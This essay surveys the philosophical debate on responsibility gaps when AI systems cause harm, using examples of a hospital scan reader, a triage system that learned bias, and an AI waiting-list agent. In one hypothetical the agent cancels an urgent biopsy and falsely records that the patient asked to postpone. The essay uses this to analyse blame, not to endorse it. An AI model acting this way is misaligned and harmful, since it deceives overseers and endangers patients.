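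When hundreds of people are responsible, a victim cannot question them all, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. His objection to singling people out seems too strong, given what he says about whom to approach first. The patient has a good reason to start with the clinic's director and not with a safety consultant who once advised the developer. Porter offers a more definite rule. She would trace responsibility to the people who made the final decision to complete, approve or use the system, which would exclude a computer scientist whose discovery ended up in it. She also suggests requiring those decision-makers to give their names and record their reasons.

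Such records would help when people are responsible but the victim cannot find them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a true responsibility gap with the example of someone who steps in chewing gum when the person to blame for dropping it is long gone. The paper treats the Channel ferry disaster in the same way, because several people were responsible but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

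The abundance also depends on reading the obligation clause broadly. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has a general duty to guard against its usual risks. This is plausible for the director but less so for a technician who kept the developer's computers running, even though his work also contributed to the harm.

The patient might object that a duty to explain is much weaker than blame, since people can fulfil it by talking. Most writers understand a responsibility gap as a gap in blame, which would remain even if a dozen people answered all her questions. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where people need someone to be responsible, and he argues that a fair and workable practice of answering for harm would meet that need. Such a practice would encourage care and maintain trust, and people could still blame anyone whose answers revealed a fault.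 He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say what else they need.

In the pacemaker case, there may be little reason to blame anyone. If everyone was careful, the patient gains little from blame, and she can be compensated without it. Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers is harder. The relatives of the dead want someone to acknowledge a crime, and a commander who explains that he took every precaution is describing an accident. But if no human intended the killing or carelessly risked it, it may have been an accident, terrible as that would be for the relatives to hear.

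### Supervising a machine

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) questions whether the machine acts independently enough to create a gap in responsibility. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a limited kind, since they pursue goals and follow rules. But people set those goals, watch how the machine performs and can stop or change it. He therefore describes the machine as a junior partner under someone's authority and thinks the person in charge answers for it roughly as a commander answers for subordinates.

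Nyholm compares people and the automated machines they supervise to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. By the same reasoning, a driver who watches her car on autopilot and can take over is responsible for how it drives. If the company monitors its cars and keeps updating them until they drive as it wants, the company's engineers are responsible instead. Often both descriptions fit, because the passenger chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm does not decide who is more responsible in that case, but he suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works.

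Unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. As Nyholm points out, someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. But he accepts that a real gap in responsibility could arise if people completely lost control of an advanced robot.

Nyholm also describes a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions. This is a better comparison for unforeseen harm than the bank robbery, because the adult in that case wanted the robbery to happen. If the child suddenly throws the rake and hits a neighbour, the parent owes the neighbour an apology. Whether the parent also deserves blame depends on whether she was watching, whether she could have stopped the child and whether the child had thrown things before.

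A supervisor also needs a real chance to intervene. Jacinta had only a few seconds, which was not enough. A company that updates its cars after a crash can prevent the next one, but its supervision came too late for the person in the first. The clinic's director can watch only the overall figures, so her supervision makes her responsible for how the system performs over time, but much less so for this one mistake.

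### Taking responsibility by declaration

If too many people are answerable for a harm, one of them could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens wanted commanders to accept blame in advance, but accepting blame does not make a person at fault.

Answerability is a better candidate, because people can take on duties at will. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a new duty. The philosopher David Enoch thinks that Williams's lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, make himself responsible by an act of will. Kiener has argued that suitably placed people can do the same for harm caused by AI. The usual objection is that saying "I am responsible" cannot by itself make someone responsible.

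Kiener can reply by appealing to strict answerability. If the director is already answerable, along with many others, her declaration permits the patient to hold her in particular to account rather than creating her responsibility. The patient therefore does her no injustice by singling her out.

This makes the power to take responsibility more believable but also more limited. A stranger who read about the case and declared herself responsible could promise to pay the patient's medical bills, but she could not justify decisions in which she took no part. The power therefore seems to depend mostly on a person's earlier involvement.

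Companies could also abuse the practice by having a junior employee take responsibility so that victims stop asking questions. On Kiener's account, the others would remain answerable, and the patient could ignore the volunteer and question them instead. Perhaps nobody would volunteer. The clinic could prevent this by requiring the director, as a condition of her job, to answer for the system's mistakes. She would then have taken responsibility by accepting the job, before anybody came to harm.

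### Would a gap be so bad?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps arise, or that they matter much. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks. If it injures bystanders, she is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. People who act recklessly or maliciously are also to blame. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took care, and Königs asks what difference the machine's autonomy makes then. People who believe in gaps need to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused the harm but is blameless because the machine was autonomous.

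The pacemaker case does not meet this challenge. If an ordinary X-ray machine had developed a fault that no inspection could reveal, the director would have been equally blameless. The case looks like a gap only when compared with a human radiologist who missed the same obvious tumour, as Himmelreich's third condition requires. Königs objects that the result then depends on which human we imagine, since a radiologist who was reading her messages would be to blame but one who was having a stroke would not.

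He considers two worries about any remaining gaps in responsibility: that they would encourage harmful behaviour, and that armies using autonomous weapons would violate the laws of war. He finds neither serious. His point about carelessness partly answers the first, because if careless people are still to blame, a gap does not make carelessness acceptable. But this assumes that others can tell who was careless, which is difficult without a settled standard of care.

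Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for a result. His argument concerns tragic choices, where moral demands cannot be reconciled and whatever a person does leaves a moral stain. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old, may face such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each approach has drawbacks. Handing the choice to another person, for instance, leaves that person with the burden. A machine feels no such burden, so delegating to it can have fewer drawbacks, but only if people accept the responsibility gap. Danaher claims this only for some cases, and he warns that some machine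 designs make the burden heavier.

But someone has to decide how the machine will choose. Whoever sets it to favour patients with more years to live faces the doctor's conflict in advance, for thousands of patients, though that may be easier to bear than choosing at a bedside. Danaher makes a good case for sparing people guilt and blame, but a weaker one for excusing them from explaining their decisions. The family of a patient who dies can still ask why the hospital prefers younger people, and the doctor's relief is no reason to refuse them an answer.

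The philosophers Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is itself bad for a person, which gives some reason to let machines make decisions where the risk of wrongdoing is high. This reason to welcome responsibility gaps does not depend on tragic choices. The people who would otherwise have decided benefit, but the victim may be worse off because they lose someone to hold responsible.

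### Being responsible and holding responsible

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think the debate about responsibility gaps has made little progress because it repeats an older one about what responsibility is. On the traditional view, whether a person is responsible depends on facts about her, such as what she controlled and knew, and others should hold her responsible only if she is. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson reversed this order, arguing that people are responsible because of how others hold them responsible, through reactions such as resentment.

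Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by which view of responsibility they seem to assume. Sparrow, who believes in responsibility gaps, starts from control and similar capacities. Himmelreich starts from the same capacities but denies that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from people's practices, as Strawson did, and also find no gap. None of the seven combines Strawson's view with a belief in gaps. This isn't surprising, because if practices make people responsible, and people can adapt those practices to new machines, a gap looks like a sign that they haven't done so yet.

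Practices of blame can be mistaken, though. If most people started blaming toddlers, toddlers would not become blameworthy. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting, but then they have to explain what makes it fitting to resent the clinic's director, and they are likely to rely again on her control and knowledge.

The diagnosis explains why some of these authors are arguing about different things, but it does not address other disagreements. Kiener and Königs differ over whether "responsibility" should mean answerability or blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a gap is itself defective and should be replaced with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Sparrow and Himmelreich agree that responsibility requires control, but Sparrow thinks a commander has to control the killing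 itself, while Himmelreich thinks control over the risk of a killing is enough. The clinic's director could not control whether the system noticed this woman's tumour, so if the patient blames her for anything, it will have to be for how many women relied on the system without a radiologist's check, which she did control.

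## Are the people who trained a system responsible for what it decides?

As a group, the people who trained the system had far more influence on how it reads a scan than the clinic's director, who only bought it. But most of them had very little influence individually. Each person's responsibility depends on what they controlled and could foresee.

### From authors to managers

The system that drafts the hospital's reports learned to write from other people's text, including thousands of old radiology reports. A radiologist who wrote one of those reports controlled only her own words. She wrote them for a colleague, perhaps years before such systems existed, and may never learn that a developer used them. She helped cause the drafts, but she had no duty to guard against what a stranger's machine might do with her report, so she isn't answerable even by Kiener's generous test. Someone who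 plants false medical claims online, hoping developers will train on them, is to blame, however, because she intends the harm.

A labeller knows what her labels are for, so she has a duty to take care and can be asked how she worked. She deserves no blame for mislabelling a barely visible tumour if she was careful. But if she rushed through four hundred scans while watching television, she is to blame for sloppy work, though perhaps not for harm to any particular patient.

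Raters mostly follow instructions. If the developer's guide tells them to prefer short reports, and the system learns to leave out doubts as a result, the person who wrote the guide did more to cause that than any rater. A rater who noticed the problem and told nobody may still be slightly at fault.

Engineers have much more control, even when they don't design the product directly. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas, Howard and Lacey, 2021) discusses programs that design objects such as spacecraft antennas by imitating evolution. The program starts with random designs and scores each one. It keeps mostly the best, combines and randomly alters them to make new designs, and repeats this until one scores high enough. No engineer draws the antenna, and the result may surprise everyone. But people decide how the program represents a design, which limits what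 it can produce, and they write the scoring formula. If the formula has a loophole, a dangerous design can score well. Douglas and colleagues hold the program's developers and the designers who use it responsible for flaws in the product. Similarly, the engineers who trained the scan reader could not foresee the pacemaker problem, but they knew that training can go wrong in such ways. They would have been negligent not to look for such problems.

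Whoever chooses the objective makes a moral decision about patients, because the choice affects how many women will have a missed tumour and how many will have a false alarm. That person can estimate both numbers before release, so they are answerable for them. They are to blame if, for example, they accepted more missed tumours only to make the product look better in a sales brochure.

The managers who release the system can refuse to sell it, even if they have never looked at a scan. They know about the system only from test results and their staff, but they also decide how much testing to pay for. They are answerable for the system as a whole, and blameworthy if they ignored a warning. They may be accountable even if they did nothing wrong. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that a society can make people accountable because of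 their position, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay. If anyone owes the patient compensation, it will probably be the company, because it has more money than its labellers.

### Many hands

With so many contributors, a patient may struggle to find anyone to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits Dennis Thompson with an early description of it, based on government officials who contribute to a policy in different ways. People in such groups also tend to play down the moral importance of their own actions. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more strictly in a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They say it arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual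 member responsible.

Cooper and colleagues describe how machine learning makes this worse. One team collects data and turns a vague aim into a task for the system to learn. Other people choose the type of model, train many versions and pick the one that scores best. Still others monitor it after release. Bias may enter with the data and grow when a team chooses between versions. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the finished product fails, that company can say it never meant its model for breast scans, and the developer can say nobody warned it.

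Developers can also use statistics as an excuse. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a system for detecting skin cancer is 94 percent accurate in tests. When the system misdiagnoses a patient, the developer can say it expected some errors. If accuracy later falls well below 94 percent, the developer can call that a bug, even if the cause was negligence.

Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". If companies recorded who chose the data, who set the objective and what the test results were, investigators could usually work out who did what, though they might find that a great many people each contributed a tiny amount.

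### Measuring a contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure such contributions. A person scores 0 if their act did not help cause the outcome. If it did, they score 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make their act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one person's vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner scores 1.

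Suppose five radiologists label a training scan by majority vote, and the majority marks it clear although it shows a faint tumour. If the vote was 3–2, any of the three could have corrected the label by switching their vote, so *k* is 0 and each of them scores 1. The two who voted "suspicious" score 0. If the vote was 4–1, one other member of the majority would have had to switch before a single vote could change the label, so *k* is 1 and each of the four scores 1/2. If the vote was 5–0, two others would have had to switch first, so *k* is 2 and each of the five scores 1/3.

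These scores add up to 3 after the 3–2 vote and to 5/3 after the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The measure fits Kiener's view that responsibility cannot be cut up like a pie better than it fits Tibebu and Shemtaga's axiom that the shares add up to 1.

The label is one of many that affect how the system reads a patient's scan. Training is more complicated than voting, but a vote is a useful simplification. Suppose the system gives each new scan whichever label most of the similar training scans have, and all 1,001 similar scans are labeled "clear". Five hundred other labels would have to change before changing any one label could change the result, so each label's score is 1/501.

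The threshold can matter far more. If a lower threshold would have caught this patient's tumour, the person who chose the higher one could have changed the outcome alone and scores 1. If the system would have flagged the scan had a missed tumour counted as much as fifty false alarms instead of twenty, whoever chose the objective also scores 1. Unlike a single label, the objective affects how the training program uses every example.

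Rare cases are an exception, such as the two faint tumours that one radiologist mislabelled. If those were the only two examples of their type, and the system would have flagged the patient's scan only if both labels had been right, each label scores 1/2, but the radiologist scores 1 if we count both labels as one decision. The score depends partly on how we divide up people's decisions, and Chockler and Halpern accept that the right choice of variables may not be obvious.

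The radiologist could not have known that these two labels would matter so much. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

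The same calculation works for a labeller. Suppose she marks a faint tumour clear and thinks each of her four colleagues has an even chance of doing the same. There is a 6/16 chance that exactly two will agree with her, giving her a score of 1. There is a 4/16 chance that three will, for a score of 1/2, and a 1/16 chance that all four will, for a score of 1/3. Otherwise they outvote her and she scores 0. Her degree of blame for the wrong label is about 0.52. Her degree of blame for harm to a future patient is usually far smaller, because one label rarely matters. Chockler and Halpern also allow us to use what someone should have known instead of what she knew, so a labeller who ignored her training could get a higher figure.

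### What the number leaves out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and alternatives out of their measure of responsibility. They say that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done. The person who chose the higher threshold scores 1, but she may have been right to choose it, because the lower one would have led to 500 more healthy women being called back.

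The measure also doesn't account for how careful people were or what their duties were. A labeller who studied the scan gets the same score as one who guessed, if both gave the same label. A technician who could have stopped the project by switching off the computers may score 1, although it was never his job to judge the system.

What a person is to blame for can also depend on whether others were at fault. *Being implicated* describes a large group that pours a boat-paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source said it was harmless. Adam pours in the same solvent knowing that it is toxic. Together they pour in far more than enough to kill the fish, so Adam's small amount makes no difference. The paper argues that people can fairly resent Adam's recklessness, but not blame him for the dead fish as they could if everyone had been reckless. By this reasoning, a careless labeller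 with careful colleagues is to blame for her carelessness, but if all the labellers guess, each may also be to blame for the harm. The formula would give her the same score in both cases.

*Who Is Responsible* takes a much harsher view. If villagers stone someone to death, the paper holds each of them fully responsible, and the same applies if a million people knowingly kill someone by each dropping a grain of sand. This view is plausible for labellers who knowingly help build a system for finding and killing a dictator's critics. It does not fit radiologists who label breast scans to help find cancer, because they aren't knowingly taking part in a harm.

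Someone may also be responsible for organising work so that nobody can be held responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories that each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 are enough to kill the fish in a river. The first factory dumps its pollutant, and then the second does too. Under the paper's strict test, a party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived, whatever the other did. The first factory could not, because the second could still have dumped its pollutant, and the second could not, because the first had already dumped enough to kill the fish. If the first had held back, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for their deaths if it dumped its pollutant. The first factory is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which the paper calls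 second-order responsibility.

They also give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned a reviewer. A manager at an AI company who never asked anyone to check the labels for rare tumours is in much the same position. She cannot excuse herself by saying that none of her staff had the job of finding the mistake.

### Parents, teachers and dog trainers

Sparrow compared a weapon's programmers to the parents of grown children. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) instead compares developers to the parents of younger children. Parents can be responsible for an accident they didn't intend. They should know whether their child needs glasses before she cycles to school, just as people should know whether an AI system invents facts before they trust it with a credit card. Parents can be at fault for how they taught a child, what they allowed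 her to do or how they supervised her. With AI, these faults may be split between organisations, as when a developer trains a system badly and a hospital gives it a task it isn't ready for and fails to watch it.

In some ways developers have fewer excuses than parents. Developers can test a system in 10,000 situations before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it develops a fault, which parents cannot do with a child. Parents also have to let a child make more of her own decisions as she grows up, but nobody owes that independence to a system that reads medical scans. However, parents know their child well, while a developer may sell its system to hundreds of hospitals it has never visited.

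The comparison with teachers is less useful. A medical school is not usually responsible when a former student misses a tumour ten years later, because she can question what she was taught, seek more training and answer for her own work. The scan-reading system does none of this, so its makers can't say that responsibility passed to it when training ended. A closer comparison is a school that licenses a student who failed the exam, because managers sometimes release a system despite bad test results.

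In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) responds to the philosopher John Sullins, who compares robots to guide dogs. When a guide dog does well, people praise both the trainer and the dog, and Sullins thinks a robot might share responsibility in a similar way. Balogh objects that a dog has a temperament before anyone trains it, whereas people create everything about a machine. Even a machine that learns depends on people to design and train it. Balogh concludes that a machine, unlike a dog, cannot share responsibility.

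The conclusion about dogs is doubtful, because an inborn temperament doesn't give a dog any understanding of right and wrong. But the difference affects what excuses a trainer has. A dog trainer can say the dog was born nervous, but a developer that trained a system from scratch can't make that kind of excuse, because it also chose the starting point. A developer that began with another company's model is more like someone who adopts an adult dog with an unknown past. The new owner didn't make the dog dangerous, but should find out how it behaves before leaving it with children.

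### Making amends without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses the example of a family dinner to explain what engineers owe to people their systems harm. A child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap. His parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded him, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

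Goetze calls parents morally entangled with their child's behaviour, because it is unclear where their influence ends and the child's own agency begins. Engineers are in a similar position because they choose the training data, create the reward, adjust the settings and judge by their own goals when training has succeeded. Their influence is therefore hard to separate from whatever else the training produced. Goetze accepts that engineers may not be to blame when the system does harm, but thinks they should do much of what a person at fault would have to do: apologise, help the victim, explain what happened and try to stop it from happening again. In return, they can take some credit when the system does good, as parents do for a well-behaved child.

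This requires more of the engineers than Kiener's duty to answer, because an explanation doesn't pay for cancer treatment. An earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021), distinguishes accepting fault from taking on and fulfilling obligations. Under this distinction, an engineer can promise to repair a system without admitting negligence.

Goetze's account of how strong the duty is seems less convincing. On this account, entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. An engineer who cares only about her salary would then owe patients less than a colleague who loves the work, even if both made the same choices. What they controlled is a better guide to what they owe. Goetze's emphasis on unclear boundaries is also odd. If the developer's records showed exactly which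 engineer's choice caused the missed tumour, that clarity would surely not weaken her duty to the patient.

The parents can do everything people expect of them at the dinner, but a junior engineer cannot withdraw a product or pay for two years of cancer care. So the company would have to take on most of the duties Goetze describes, with its engineers helping to explain and repair the system.

### Who decides that nobody is responsible?

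Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that if nobody is responsible for a machine, it will be because people chose that arrangement, not because the machine is complicated. Researchers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what gets built, but in her view Matthias and Sparrow write as if technology developed by a logic of its own. For a responsibility gap to arise, people would have to make two separate decisions, first to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and then to accept that nobody has to answer for them.

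Johnson points out that people make each other accountable through laws, contracts, professional codes and ordinary expectations. They could do the same for AI, and she thinks they have good reason to, because it would pressure developers to make their products safe.

When Johnson wrote this, machines like these were mostly a prediction. Developers have since released many systems whose individual outputs they cannot fully explain. People have therefore largely made the first decision, but they can still refuse to make the second. Her argument is strongest for accountability and liability, because a society can decide who must explain a harm or pay for it. It cannot decide that a careful labeller was careless, though it can set the standard of care. If regulators required developers to test scan readers with every common type of pacemaker, a developer that skipped the test would be at fault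 for the pacemaker error, which may now be nobody's fault.

### Bias that the system learned accurately

Suppose the hospital also uses a system to decide which women with symptoms get an early appointment. The developer trained it on 50,000 past decisions by the hospital's doctors. Without realising it, those doctors took women less seriously if they spoke the local language badly. Among women with equally serious symptoms, they gave early appointments to 60 percent of fluent speakers and 40 percent of the others. The system learns to do the same, and it gets an excellent score when the developer tests how often it agrees with the doctors.

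The system does what its developer trained it to do, so the argument from unpredictability doesn't apply here. The doctors are answerable for how they treated their own patients, and perhaps to blame for it. But none of them chose to apply those habits to future patients, and each of their 50,000 decisions made almost no difference to the system on its own. The important choice was to train the system on what doctors had decided instead of on which women turned out to need urgent treatment. Whoever made that choice could have compared the two groups before release. Biased records are a well-known problem, so failing to check for bias was negligent. The hospital shares responsibility if it had reason to suspect its doctors of bias and handed over the records without a warning.

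The developer is responsible for continuing an unfair practice if it could easily have stopped it, even if the doctors would have treated these women just as badly. It can reasonably reply that it caused no extra harm, at least at the first hospital. But if it sells the system to other hospitals, it also spreads the bias to places whose own doctors may have been fairer.

An individual patient may find it hard to prove that the bias harmed her. Out of 100 women who speak the language badly, the system refuses 60 an early appointment. It would refuse 40 if it treated them like fluent speakers. So 20 women lost an early appointment because of the bias, but perhaps nobody can tell which 20. Cooper and colleagues ask whether accountability in such cases is owed to everyone who faced the higher risk or only to those who suffered harm. The whole group has a good claim to an explanation and an apology,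 because the system gave every woman in it worse odds. Compensation is harder to divide, since 40 of the 60 would have been refused anyway.

### Systems that keep learning

Matthias thought makers lose most control when a system keeps learning after release. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. They imagine a system controlled by a table of instructions. They hold the designer fully responsible for the system's behaviour if it cannot alter the table, and think the designer still has strong moral responsibility if it can alter the whole table.

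The developer still seems responsible for a system that goes on learning after release, because somebody decided to allow that. The developer could have kept the system fixed. The developer could also test every new version before a hospital uses it, and keep an old version to return to. If the system learns to do something harmful that such tests would have caught, the developer can't excuse itself by saying that the system changed after release.

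Still, some control passes to the hospital. Suppose the scan reader goes on learning from the reviewers' signatures. When a reviewer with thirty seconds per scan signs a report that missed a tumour, the training program labels the scan as clear because she signed. The reviewers are now labelling training data, perhaps without knowing it, and the hospital's schedule affects the training. After a year, the system misses more faint tumours than it did when it was new.

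The developer can fairly say that the hospital helped cause this, but the developer decided that a signature would count as proof, and it should have known how little time many reviewers get. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that how much supervision developers decide to expect from users can change how much responsibility each side has. If the developer told the hospital that its reviewers were training the system and gave it a way to check the results, the hospital is responsible for ignoring them. If the developer never mentioned that the reviewers were training the system, it remains mostly responsible for the decline.

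## Does an AI system have the capacities that moral responsibility requires?

Few people would blame the scan reader itself, since it only gives each scan a number. An AI agent is a harder case. Suppose the clinic uses one to run its waiting list. Its developer built it on a language model, a system that learned to write by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human text. The agent reads referral letters, books appointments and writes to patients, and the clinic has told it to keep late appointments to a minimum. One woman's urgent biopsy is going to be late, so the agent cancels it and falsely records that she asked to postpone. Nobody at the clinic told the agent to falsify anything, and a clerk who did the same would deserve blame.

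The agent had the woman's records and could have left her appointment alone, so it seems to meet the knowledge and control conditions, at least loosely. But a toddler who pushes a vase off a table may also control what he does and know the vase will break. Philosophers have therefore proposed that a responsible being needs something more, such as intentions of its own, an ability to act for moral reasons, consciousness or a capacity to suffer punishment. The agent isn't responsible just because the woman might otherwise have nobody to blame, any more than a hurricane is responsible for the damage it does because no human is, as List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*.

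### Intentions of its own

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model cannot be responsible because nothing it produces is its own act. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires commitment. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, which she can later defend or disown, while someone who hits a friend during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

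Keshet's second premise is that a being can commit itself only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can regard its actions as its own. When a woman looks out the window and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic intentionality and the thermometer's derived intentionality. He adds that the free will required for responsibility consists of intrinsic intentionality and ownership of one's actions, so unpredictability alone is not enough.

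Keshet then argues that language models have neither, because of how they work. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and a program picks one, often partly at random (sampling). The same request can therefore produce different answers, but a random pick is not a choice. The model learned which words tend to follow which, and Keshet thinks it has no access to what the words refer to. It may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and give another a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two.

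Keshet describes training as next-word prediction alone and says sampling plays no part in it. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which shaped the waiting-list agent's behaviour according to its results and not just its resemblance to human text. The agent can also work on one task for hours, making a plan, checking the calendar, noticing a failed booking and trying something else.

These facts weaken part of the argument. An agent that changes a real calendar and then reads it again is dealing with more than relations between words. Keshet also accepts that an action with ordinary causes can be free as long as the agent responds to reasons, but he says that models follow statistical patterns instead. The two descriptions may both be true. Suppose the agent brings a biopsy forward when it learns that a patient's symptoms are worse, but not when it learns that she has changed her phone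 number. Its behaviour then responds to reasons, whatever calculations produce it, and a cell-by-cell description of a brain wouldn't mention reasons either.

Keshet's central claim still stands, because a system can pursue a goal for a long time without the goal meaning anything to it. A chess program can work towards checkmate for sixty moves, and hardly anyone thinks it cares about winning. But Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a purely physical basis, and he doesn't say how anyone could tell whether a machine had it. He gives good reasons not to assume that the waiting-list agent means what it writes, though he doesn't show that further training could never make it do so.

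His claim that a model's output involves no self-reference is more doubtful. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments in which models could partly predict their own behaviour, and others in which models trained to have a particular tendency could describe it when asked. In one experiment, a researcher inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and tested whether this changed the model's reports about its own state. The model showed some awareness of the change, but very unreliably. So if the agent tells the woman that it cancelled her biopsy to improve the clinic's figures, that may be the actual cause or only a plausible explanation.

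### Can something that feels nothing act morally?

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She says it is hurting her and asks it to move, and it does. Véliz doubts that the zombie moved because of the woman's pain, since it has never felt pain itself. In her view, a being can act for moral reasons only if it values things, and it can value things only if it can feel. She follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. The "values" of a machine without feelings would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

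Some of Véliz's other arguments fit older systems better than current ones. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. But a patient can now tell the waiting-list agent that she will lose her job if she misses another morning's work, and it may offer her an evening appointment. Véliz also imagines a program with a rule against making people cry. It would not vaccinate children until somebody added an exception, and it would go wrong again in the next unusual case. Language models don't depend on such exceptions, and most would get the vaccination case right. They still make moral mistakes, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts as evidence against robust moral competence. But even if a system judged every case perfectly, Véliz would deny that it was a moral agent if it felt nothing.

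Véliz supports this with the example of psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can repeat moral arguments but feel no guilt or sympathy. If they are not full moral agents, as some philosophers think, then intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so the example suggests that moral agency requires moral emotions, not just any feeling. Véliz answers that a being that felt nothing could not feel guilt. That is true, but it supports her view only if moral agency requires emotions such as guilt.

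In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require experience of any kind. She imagines a team that can give a robot every sophisticated ability except consciousness, and she thinks the robot could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Many ordinary mental states involve no feeling. A traveller may take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without any experience of believing it. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the board and share what she knows, without any particular feeling of wanting. Semler thinks the robot would have to apply moral concepts in new situations, not just repeat moral words, and distinguish moral rules from conventions. For example, it would have to see that hitting a colleague is wrong in a way that wearing pyjamas to work is not.

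Her examples make it plausible that a machine could have beliefs and intentions without consciousness. They are less convincing about caring, because they all involve people who can feel. The teacher may feel nothing when she reaches for the marker, but she would probably be disappointed if her pupils learned nothing. Véliz could say that this is why teaching matters to the teacher, and that nothing could matter to the robot in that way. An example involving a human being probably cannot settle the question, since anyone we chose would have felt something.

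Véliz also worries that blaming machines would let the people who make and use them escape blame, which would encourage recklessness. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about whether machines have the capacities that responsibility requires. The worry also depends on the assumption that blaming the agent would reduce the blame for everyone else. If Kiener is right that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, the agent and the clinic's managers could each be fully responsible.

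### Punishing a machine

Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible, we must at least be able to imagine punishing or rewarding them. He considers punishing a military robot by stopping any wages it earned, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. But none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered, and Sparrow sets a high standard for suffering. It would have to be so real to us that, if the robot turned out to be innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something. Friction in its gears or a ban from playing chess online wouldn't count.

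Armies wanted robots so that they could fight without losing soldiers. A robot that met this standard would not serve that purpose, because losing it would be as bad as a soldier's death.

The clinic could switch the waiting-list agent off or retrain it, which would protect other patients but would not punish the agent for what it did. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. This argument is persuasive if blaming someone means thinking that they deserve to suffer. It does not apply to answerability, which does not require the ability to suffer.

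Courts also punish companies, which feel nothing. Sparrow could reply that a fine hurts a company's shareholders and employees. But many of them may have had no part in the offence, so it is odd to count their suffering as the company's punishment.

### The comparison with companies and states

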